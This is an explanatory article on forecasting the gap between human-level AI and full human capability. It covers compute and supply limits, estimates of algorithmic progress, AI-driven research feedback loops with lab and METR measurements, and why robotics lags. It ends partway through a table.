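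Advanced chip factories depend on machines made by one company, ASML. Even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines to raise world chip production by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3 a year, or a little over 50%.

Electricity is another limit. At current sales, AI chips will use at least 4% of US electricity by 2028, and a tenfold increase would take that to 40%. A hundredfold increase over the training runs possible in 2028 would cost trillions of dollars, but money may be less of a problem than it looks, because revenue from the leading AI models is already about $100 billion a year and has been growing at a rate of 5.5 times a year in 2026.

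Large projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates how long a company has to wait for new compute at different levels of investment:

| Investment in compute | What the company needs | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A data centre | 1 to 2 years |
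| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year to the wait between stages. Investors usually want to see what one stage earns before they pay for the next, so longer waits slow the growth of compute. In 2025 the trend implied a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, and allowing for these waits moved the date to about 2035.

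The calculation assumed OpenAI's compute was growing by a factor of 2.2 a year, and spending growth since then shows no sign of a slowdown yet. The waits aren't fixed either. For example, xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days.

None of these limits stops growth before 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that chip supply would allow a training run 5,000 to 300,000 times larger than GPT-4's by then.

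Training text may run out earlier. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that a model with about 200 times GPT-4's compute might need 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023, much of it junk. Developers can train on the same text a few times. Todd thinks reinforcement learning largely solves the problem, because the model generates its own training material.

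### Todd's argument about 2030

Todd concludes that AGI will probably arrive by about 2030 or else progress will slow markedly. He defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, which is close to full human capability.

He starts from the idea that AI is most likely to reach a new level while the compute and the number of researchers behind it are growing fastest. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and no field can keep growing that fast for long.

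80,000 Hours estimates that if compute growth fell to 50% a year, progress that used to take two years would take three to five. If the research workforce also stopped growing quickly, the same progress would take five to seven years. The chance of AGI arriving in any given year would therefore be lower after the slowdown than before it. Todd expects the outcome to become clear between 2028 and 2032.

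His probabilities are less stark than this summary. He gives about a 40% chance that AI has transformative effects within the next few years, 30% that this happens somewhat later but before 2036, and 30% to everything else, including a wait of decades. He says these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

The argument also depends on how firm the limits on compute growth are. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC has invested only $150 billion in the past five years and could spend far more if AI earned trillions. But a new chip factory takes four or five years to build, so money that arrives in 2029 can't prevent a slowdown in 2030. If AI needs a new kind of discovery, 2030 may not be special, because the discovery could come before or after compute growth slows.

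### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, using invented numbers, that full human capability requires a millionfold increase in effective compute. The number of years this takes is the logarithm of a million divided by the logarithm of effective compute's yearly growth factor. If compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and the increase takes 5.1 years. If compute growth slows to 1.4-fold a year, it takes 9.6 years. If algorithmic progress also slows, to 1.5-fold a year, it takes 18.6 years.

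The size of the requirement is itself unknown, so the table also shows a thousandfold and a billionfold increase:

| Yearly growth (compute × algorithms) | Thousandfold | Millionfold | Billionfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 3 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years | 7.7 years |
| 1.4 × 3 | 4.8 years | 9.6 years | 14.4 years |
| 1.4 × 1.5 | 9.3 years | 18.6 years | 27.9 years |

80,000 Hours estimates that effective compute increased about 300,000-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-4, so a millionfold increase would be a slightly larger jump on a logarithmic scale. Nobody knows whether reaching full human capability would take one such jump or several.

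In the millionfold case, slower compute growth adds four and a half years and slower algorithmic progress adds another nine. Researchers know much less about the second effect.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by choosing a level of performance and tracking how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. If one model reaches a test score with 100 units of compute and another reaches it a year later with 25, methods have improved fourfold. Some researchers plot the compute used by models of similar ability over time. Others fit a statistical model that relates each system's performance to its compute and release date.

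In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithms for training language models improved about 3 times a year. Ho reviews this and later estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. They include a 2025 study that he led himself and one by Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who looked at how quickly developers can match an existing model with less compute:

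| Estimate | Improvement per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | 6 times | 2 to 50 |
| The same study, direct comparison of models | 10 times | 2 to 400 |
| The same study, simpler statistical method | 20 times | 7 to 40 |
| Scher, 2025 (median of his results: 16 times) | 20 times | 2 to 200 |

Ho's own best guess for algorithmic progress is about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. In the illustrative calculation, with compute growth already down to 1.4 times a year, the low figure would give 13.4 years and the high figure 3.3 years. Uncertainty about the current rate of algorithmic progress therefore changes the date more than the expected slowdown in compute does.

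The ranges are wide partly because companies seldom publish how much compute they used. With so little data, a single pair of models can produce an absurd estimate. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. The two companies were using different methods at the same time, so the difference doesn't measure a month of progress. If it did, a fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of over 200 million times a year.

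Most statistical models of algorithmic progress assume that every company's methods are equally good on a given date. If companies with more compute also tend to have better methods, this assumption skews the models' estimates. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could reduce Ho's 2024 estimate of the growth rate to as little as a ninth of its value.

Some estimates also measure catching up with existing models, which is easier than advancing beyond them. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's ability with about 3% of its training compute. That 3% leaves out the compute used to train the original model, so the gain looks enormous. But distillation can't produce an ability that no existing model has, and forecasts of human-level AI or full human capability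 are about such abilities. A lower figure than Scher's is therefore probably right for those forecasts, though some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three well-known estimates of algorithmic progress, all about 3 or 4 times a year, agree by coincidence. Two are about the compute needed to train a model, and the third is about the compute needed to run one.

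Much of what these studies count as better algorithms is better data. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren, 2025) argues this but notes that changes in method have recently begun to contribute more. Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Dwarkesh Podcast, September 2026). They took the best-known public training recipe and a new public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. Over the six years, better text reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

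The combined gain was only 1.57 times a year, about half the yearly multiple in Ho's 2024 estimate. The experiment used small models and easy tests, and it left out reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress. It also didn't measure the benefit of changes that mainly keep very large training runs from breaking down.

Better data could help sustain progress during a compute slowdown because it needs fewer new chips than bigger models do. A company could keep paying experts to write examples even if TSMC couldn't deliver new chips. However, most of the improvement in the experiment came from choosing better pages from the same web archive, which developers can't keep doing indefinitely.

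### Methods that work better at scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that algorithmic progress has depended on compute growth. The paper compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design developers mostly used before 2017. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

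The transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. If that trend held up to the compute of a typical leading model in 2023, even an early transformer would be about 350 times as efficient as an LSTM. The measured benefit of this one invention rose every year because developers built larger models.

The benefit of a second change also depended on scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended that developers with more compute should mainly make their models bigger. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. This correction matters little for small models, but at 2023 scale it gave a 3.7-fold gain.

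All the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues counted combined for a gain of only 2.6 times. That brings the total gain to about 3,400 times, or nearly twelve doublings, and the two scale-dependent changes account for more than ten of those doublings. Ho's 2024 study estimated a gain of 22,000 times from 2012 to 2023, which leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained.

The result also shows how much the measured rate depends on the comparison. Many recent models use a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network processes each word. This makes them about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any size. If a company trained ever larger models of this type, its measured progress would be 63% a year compared with an LSTM and zero compared with an ordinary transformer. The 63% depends on growing compute, so those gains would not continue if compute stayed flat.

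The evidence has large gaps. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusions extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. The LSTM might have done better with more careful tuning. The study also stops in 2023, before developers made reinforcement learning work on a large scale. Ho adds that AI capabilities improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

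### Experiments need compute too

Researchers need experiments to find even a method that works at any size. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." A laboratory has to run a large test to identify them. Other ideas work only at larger scale. Training GPT-2 to reason step by step would have been a waste of time, because a model has to solve some problems correctly before it can learn from its successes.

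Erdil's late dates rest partly on this need for experiments. He adds that most of the important innovations appear to be useless at small scale, so there's no reason to expect algorithmic progress to continue at the same speed once compute growth slows. He admits that the arguments are "not very strong".

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the idea into a forecast. They write A for the quality of algorithms and E for the compute spent on experiments, and use a standard economic model of research:

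dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve, and λ measures how much extra experimental compute helps. Over time, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If compute doubles half as often, algorithmic efficiency eventually does too, and so does METR's time horizon.

This result depends on ideas getting harder to find. At 50% growth a year, AI companies would still have over seven times as much compute after five years. That would be more than enough to keep progress going if ideas stayed equally easy to find, but it isn't enough in the model, where each new improvement needs more experiments than the last.

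In the illustrative calculation, strict proportionality gives slower progress than the third row of the table. If algorithms improve 3x a year when compute grows 5x a year, they would improve only 1.26x a year when compute grows 1.4x. A millionfold increase would then take 24 years.

Whitfill and colleagues based their own forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In that forecast, AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 if the old trend had continued. An 80% success rate on the same tasks would come seven years later than under the old trend.

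They tested part of the theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each with several sizes built using nearly the same methods. The theory implies that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the time horizon by the same amount. A single multiplier fitted the results well, though the gains seemed to shrink a little for the largest models. If that shrinkage is real, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

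Including human researchers in the model changes the result little. Halving compute growth would then cut time-horizon growth by about 45%. A more important assumption is that labour doesn't limit research. The forecast would fail if AI systems doing research could make up for missing chips, as Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues they might.

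At first sight, events since 2025 fit the theory poorly. The forecast starts from a time horizon that doubles every seven months, but since 2024 the horizon has doubled about every four months, while compute growth hasn't sped up nearly as much.

Reinforcement learning could explain recent gains even if progress depends on compute. It used a tiny share of training compute in 2024, so developers could increase it much faster than their total. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains came from reinforcement learning. According to 80,000 Hours, reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, so it can't keep growing faster than the total for long.

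If that explanation is right, the acceleration was partly a one-off and is little evidence of how fast algorithms would improve without more compute. Todd is more hopeful because a new source of progress has appeared every year or two. But they all appeared while compute was growing several-fold each year.

### The effect on the interval

A compute slowdown would delay full human capability more than human-level AI, because more of the progress needed for the later milestone would remain when the slowdown begins. Whitfill and colleagues find the same pattern in their forecasts, where delays are longer for longer tasks and higher success rates.

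The earlier invented numbers show how large the difference could be. Suppose human-level AI needs a thousandfold increase in effective compute and full human capability needs a millionfold one, and that effective compute grows fifteenfold a year for three years before it slows. Human-level AI arrives after two and a half years in every case. Full human capability would follow two and a half years later if nothing slowed, about four and a half years later if only compute growth slowed, and about eight years later if algorithmic progress also fell to 1.5 times a year.

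Someone who expects human-level AI by 2028 can therefore still expect a long wait for full human capability, even if they don't think exceptional work needs a special method. The wait would be much shorter if the two milestones were closer together. For example, if human-level AI needed a hundred-thousandfold increase, it would arrive after the slowdown had begun, and full human capability would follow about three years later, even with slower compute growth and algorithmic progress. All these figures assume that human-level AI does not speed up the research that follows.

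## Whether AI doing AI research shortens the interval

AI research is skilled work, so a system that can do most skilled work can help build its successor. If the successor is better at research, the one after it should arrive sooner. Many people in the field call this research feedback loop recursive self-improvement. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the idea to the computer scientist I. J. Good. He wrote in 1964 that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" after the first smarter-than-human machine.

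### How the loop works

A company gives AI agents some of its research work, such as writing code, running experiments or looking for better training data. Some of this work produces a method that gets the same performance from less compute. The company can then run more agents on the same chips, or use the chips to train a stronger model. Either way, it does more research each month and finds the next improvement sooner.

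AI could enormously increase the number of researchers. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the nonprofit Forethought says that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive today's biggest innovations. A company whose AI matched them could run thousands or millions of copies. But the people who build a model do many different jobs. According to Mint's *How artificial intelligence got better at building itself*, these include theory, programming, making small experiments work at full scale, finding data and checking safety, and some are harder to automate than others.

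AI doing AI research should affect the date of full human capability more than the date of human-level AI. It requires a system that is already good at research, and by the time one exists, most of the work on human-level AI is probably finished. Suppose that, at the pace of human researchers, human-level AI is 5 years away and full human capability is 15 years away. After 4 years, AI starts making all research 5 times faster. The last year of work on human-level AI then takes about two and a half months, so it arrives after 4.2 years instead of 5. Full human capability arrives after 6.2 years instead of 15, and the interval shrinks from ten years to two.

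### When each improvement comes faster than the last

Good's argument leaves out diminishing returns. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. The loop speeds up only if better AI adds research capacity faster than further improvements become harder to find.

Forecasters describe this balance with a number, r. It is the number of times software efficiency (the performance a company gets from a given amount of compute) doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. To double efficiency once, researchers have to multiply all the effort spent so far by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling also lets the same chips do twice as much research per month. The time for each doubling, compared with the previous one, is therefore:

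2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 1 | The same | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 times | Over 500 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times more efficient. At r = 2, even an endless series of doublings would take less than 21 months. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "intelligence explosion" for this case, in which capabilities would reach infinity in a finite time. Real software must reach some limit first, so the formula can only describe the early part of the process.

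The interval between the milestones covers a limited amount of progress, so the loop can shorten it even if the loop isn't self-sustaining. Suppose r is only 0.5, but a sudden supply of automated researchers cuts the first doubling to two weeks. The next four doublings take 4, 8, 16 and 32 weeks. Efficiency rises 32-fold in a little over a year, and progress slows badly only after that. If full human capability required only a 32-fold gain, the later slowdown wouldn't delay it.

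### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, concluded from past data that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns and greatly accelerate progress. Nine economists led by Tom Cunningham of METR put r close to the dividing line. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, r equals that growth rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have roughly tripled each year, which gives r = 1.

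That result depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress they use. They list several, and each implies a different r if research effort still triples each year:

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Improvement per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 1.5 times | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 times | 1 |
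| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| Ho of Epoch AI, 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

Ho's own range of 2 to 50 times a year would put r between 0.6 and 3.6. Progress would slow with every doubling at the low end and accelerate rapidly at the high end. The growth of research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026. If research effort has started growing much faster than threefold a year, dividing a recent rate of progress by an older growth rate for effort overestimates r.

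These values also come from a period when human researchers had more compute every year. Applying them to automated research assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, even if the number of chips stays the same.

### Work that AI can't speed up

If going from human-level AI to full human capability would take ten years of research at human pace, and AI makes 70% of that work five times faster, the interval shrinks to 4.4 years. The seven years of work that AI speeds up take 1.4 years, and the other three years are unchanged. Even if AI did its part instantly, the total would still be three years.

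| Share of the work AI speeds up | 5 times faster | 20 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 4.4 years | 3.4 years | 3 years |
| 90% | 2.8 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 99% | 2.1 years | 0.6 years | 0.1 years |

Raising the share of the work that AI does from 70% to 90%, at the same speed, saves more time than making AI infinitely fast at the original 70%. This follows from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives an example from Anthropic, where Claude came to write code faster than people could review it, so review became the bottleneck. That bottleneck may be temporary, since AI can learn to review code too, but the wait for large training runs to finish is harder to remove.

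Another constraint is the supply of compute for experiments, which Erdil expects automated researchers to run short of. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. They also cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If that spending was well planned, standard economic theory implies that a 1% increase in researchers would raise research effort by about a third of 1%. If that stayed true after AI replaced the researchers, doubling the number of AI researchers would increase research effort by only 26%. The loop would then sustain itself only if r were above 3. This calculation may underestimate the effect of adding AI researchers, because better methods can also reduce the compute that experiments need, and more capable researchers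 may need fewer experiments.

The AI Futures Project models these effects separately. Coding work and experiment compute together determine how many experiments a company can run, while research taste determines how much it learns from each. Once AI has automated the coding, additional coders help less and less because they have to wait for chips. Better taste still helps, and Anthropic has some evidence that AI's taste is improving. When it compared its researchers' decisions with its models', Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, did so 64% of the time.

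AI may also speed up only the parts of research that are easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model that needs two processes, each using half of the total computing. If AI makes one of them need almost no computing, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help less with designing new kinds of models than with tasks like speeding up existing code. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

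*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the lower branches, but its speed there is a poor guide to how soon it will reach the top. Similarly, a company whose agents make many improvements in one month can't assume that they will make as many the next. A better model can make harder improvements, though, so whether the pace continues depends on whether models get better before they run out of easy ones.

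### What the laboratories report

Anthropic has published a measure of how much of its research AI now does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the measure rates tasks on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (AI working without human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above.

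Claude had not reached level 5 in any area. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 5 as identifying a problem, deciding what to do about it, developing and testing a solution, and putting it into use. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude to programmers, and Mint reported that it planned to list its shares later in the year. The figures also supported a political argument. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they appeared days after Amodei called for slower AI development.

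AI can lead a large share of the work without speeding up research by as much. If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. For it to go twice as fast, the remaining 74% would also have to speed up by about half. In its risk report that same August, Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster. But according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

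In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, which measures how long the agents run, whether or not they produce anything useful. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day.

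Other figures in the same announcement are more modest. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Agents did very little of the high-level planning, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. OpenAI expects the overall pace of research to rise less than these measures do, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and experiments will still need compute.

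OpenAI also says that success rates generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. This needn't conflict with Naam's reading of the company's data, since agents can succeed more often without yet handling much longer tasks on their own. Task length matters more for the interval. Agents that finish four-hour tasks more reliably save researchers time, but someone still has to plan the months of work those tasks belong to.

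### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the loop can already sustain itself. They measure capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. Assuming r = 1 and the past relationship between compute and index scores, they find that the loop sustains itself only if one extra point raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

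The economists estimate the actual gain from the fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported in a survey. The index had risen by 16 points since Anthropic introduced its coding agent in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below 15%. The economists think the staff overestimated their speed-up, so the true figure is probably lower. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be about 2 to 4% per point.

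The 15% threshold is only as reliable as the estimate of r used to calculate it. If r were 2.1, as Ho's estimate of algorithmic progress implies, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the fourfold speed-up would exceed it. Averaging over 16 points also hides any recent increase. For example, if AI's help had doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4, the recent gain would be about 19% per point. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

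Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The economists' formula gives a similar result if the lowest figure in METR's survey is right, because a gain of 2% per point is about seven times too small. Naam doesn't dispute that AI helps improve AI, and he expects very fast progress by the standards of other technologies. He also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

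Naam's *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* challenges Davidson's argument about millions of copies. Naam thinks experiments with groups of agents suggest that adding agents solves many problems faster but adds much less ability on the hardest ones. If so, a company with a million automated researchers might finish its planned experiments sooner without finding the ideas it lacks. Naam says the data are thin. They also come from current models, and a large group of more capable researchers might divide a hard problem better. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, is a possible counterexample, since many people credit its success to a large group of agents.

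### METR's November measurement

Much of this debate predates METR's November 2026 estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the main evidence was the test scores of every model Anthropic had built, including three internal ones that were better than any publicly available model. The scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025.

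METR considered other explanations for the speed-up. Anthropic was using more compute, but METR concluded that this hadn't caused it. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up, but METR didn't think any of these could explain why it lasted.

The result surprised experts. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the internal models matter to the conclusion, because someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Todd reviewed the evidence earlier in the year in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*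 and thought an acceleration might be starting, but that it was too early to tell.

The fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's staff reported is compatible with METR's figure. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it made progress 1.8 times as fast. A fourfold speed-up on about 60% of the work, with no change in the rest, would produce that result. The other 40% would then take up nearly three quarters of the remaining time, so speeding up the same tasks further would achieve little, and more progress would have to come from automating the rest.

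A doubling doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. If coding agents had sped up research once, by a fixed amount, the scores would follow a steeper straight line, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration would make the line keep getting steeper. About a year of data isn't enough to distinguish the two when the estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3. At a constant 1.8 times the old pace, ten years of human-paced research would still take about five and a half years. For the interval to be one or two years, AI would have to speed up research much more than METR has measured.

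Some of METR's evidence suggests that AI doing AI research might shorten the interval. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic withheld parts of METR's work, including its analysis of bottlenecks.

Before these results, forecasters had considered even a large acceleration unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help. Even if he is right, the successor might not arrive much sooner than one that people helped build. The Decoder reports that compute still limits the pace in Anthropic's scenario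 for a complete loop.

### Whether faster research reaches every ability

Full human capability requires AI to match the best people at everything, including work that has little to do with AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve algorithms from the broad ones useful in the wider economy. AI needs only the narrow abilities to speed up its own improvement. It could improve faster and faster for years at programming, mathematics and other work where a computer can check the answer, while improving much more slowly at running a business or judging a novel. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

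*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that the broad abilities could lag because getting good at most things takes practice, and AI companies lack the data their models would need to get that practice. A better learning algorithm doesn't help if the data don't exist. Simulations don't help either, because automated researchers can't judge success at a task they don't yet understand.

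The need for practice is a stronger argument against a rapid rise to superintelligence than against a rapid rise to full human capability. The best people in every field became good within one lifetime, so the practice they needed was available somewhere. An AI that learned as efficiently as they did could get similar practice on the job. More research inside an AI company can't replace that practice, but the practice needn't take decades.

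Automated researchers might also discover a new learning algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues mention that a system built for narrow optimisation could find a way for models to learn from few examples and update their weights while in use. That discovery would quickly turn a narrow acceleration into a broad one.

If learning on the job is also the last ability AI needs to match a typical person, this discovery would bring human-level AI too. To reach the full range of human abilities, AI would then need only the skills that take practice in the world.

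## Whether physical work and whole occupations lengthen the interval

Many skills that take real-world practice are manual, such as wiring a house or setting a broken bone. Forecasters disagree about whether these count toward the full range of human abilities. Legg, Morris and colleagues, the LEAP panel and the AI Futures Project all leave physical work out of their definitions. The AI Impacts surveys include it in both HLMI and FAOL, and Metaculus requires robotic skill only for its harder question.

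The argument for leaving out physical work is that AGI is about intelligence, and a physicist who becomes paralysed is no less intelligent. But a surgeon's skill is also largely in the brain, which has to judge from sight and touch how to move the hand next. If full human capability means everything people can do, it is hard to justify counting composing but not surgery.

Suppose, with invented dates, that AI matches typical people at mental work in 2030 and the best people in 2033, and that robots do the same for manual work in 2037 and 2040. The interval then depends on where the forecaster counts manual work:

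| Manual work counts towards | Human-level AI | Full human capability | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither milestone | 2030 | 2033 | 3 years |
| Full human capability only | 2030 | 2040 | 10 years |
| Both milestones | 2037 | 2040 | 3 years |

The interval in the second row is long because the first date covers only mental work, while the second also covers physical work. If robots matched the best people by 2032 instead, counting manual work wouldn't lengthen the interval, because AI would still master the hardest mental work last.

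FAOL can also come later than HLMI because it requires automating whole occupations, and most jobs combine several kinds of task. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, describes a warehouse robot called Stretch that unloads heavy boxes, apparently faster than people do. An employee still has to bring it to the right place, so Stretch can do the task but not the whole job. A few jobs like this could delay FAOL for years. Physical work can't by itself explain the 56-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, though, because HLMI already covers every task, including physical ones.

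### Why manual skill has lagged

Moravec's paradox, which Erdil applies to office work, dates from the late 1980s and is especially clear in robots. Robots can do backflips, but many still struggle to climb stairs or pick up a glass of water (Fortune, 2025).

One reason is a lack of training data. Language models could learn from existing text, but hardly anyone had recorded how hands move and press during ordinary work. TechRadar's *Robots in 2026* cites Ken Goldberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who calls this a "100,000 year data gap".

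Companies are now trying to close this gap. The robot maker Figure collects videos of everyday activities from phones and wearable cameras, adding about 35 minutes of video every second, according to Леви's Russian newspaper column *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. That is 2,100 years of video per year. At this rate, one company would need 48 years to collect 100,000 years of video, but at ten times the rate, less than five. Video is also only a partial substitute for a robot's own records, because it doesn't show how hard a hand pressed.

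Robot trials are slow too. *X2Real* (2026) explains that each one needs a robot, and often a person to arrange the scene, watch for danger and put everything back afterwards. In *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) employed up to 30 full-time operators for one of the largest independent tests so far, and completed nearly 14,000 robot runs in 41 days, or about 340 a day.

Simulated practice is much faster, but it helps only where the simulation resembles reality. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. A robot that has rehearsed a routine in simulation performs it impressively until it meets a kerb or a small child that the simulation didn't include.

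Robot hardware also has limits. The best robot hands match human hands in dexterity but not in sense of touch, which lets a person find a single grain of sand by feel. A bigger battery makes the robot heavier, which drains the battery faster. A robot strong enough for heavy labour can also hurt people nearby.

Finally, employers need very reliable robots. A robot that handles 5,000 packages a day mishandles 250 of them at 95% accuracy and five at 99.9%.

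### What robots could do in 2026

In February, Rivière and Denain found that companies were already using autonomous robots to deliver food, move goods around warehouses and inspect remote sites. Robots that pick items in warehouses were more than 99% reliable, partly because their surroundings were stable and their task was simple. Most other handling and assembly remained in the laboratory, where robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. No robot could assemble a piece of IKEA furniture. In the closest attempt, a robot positioned one type of plank while a person drove the screws.

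Nguyen and colleagues ran their tests in September and October at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. They compared five models built for robots with three general-purpose language models. In one part of the study, evaluators made up tasks from whatever objects were at hand, and nobody trained the models on those tasks. In the other, each of the five robot models learned from 100 demonstrations of a task and then attempted it 25 times.

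| Preparation | Robot and tasks | Full success |
|---|---|---|
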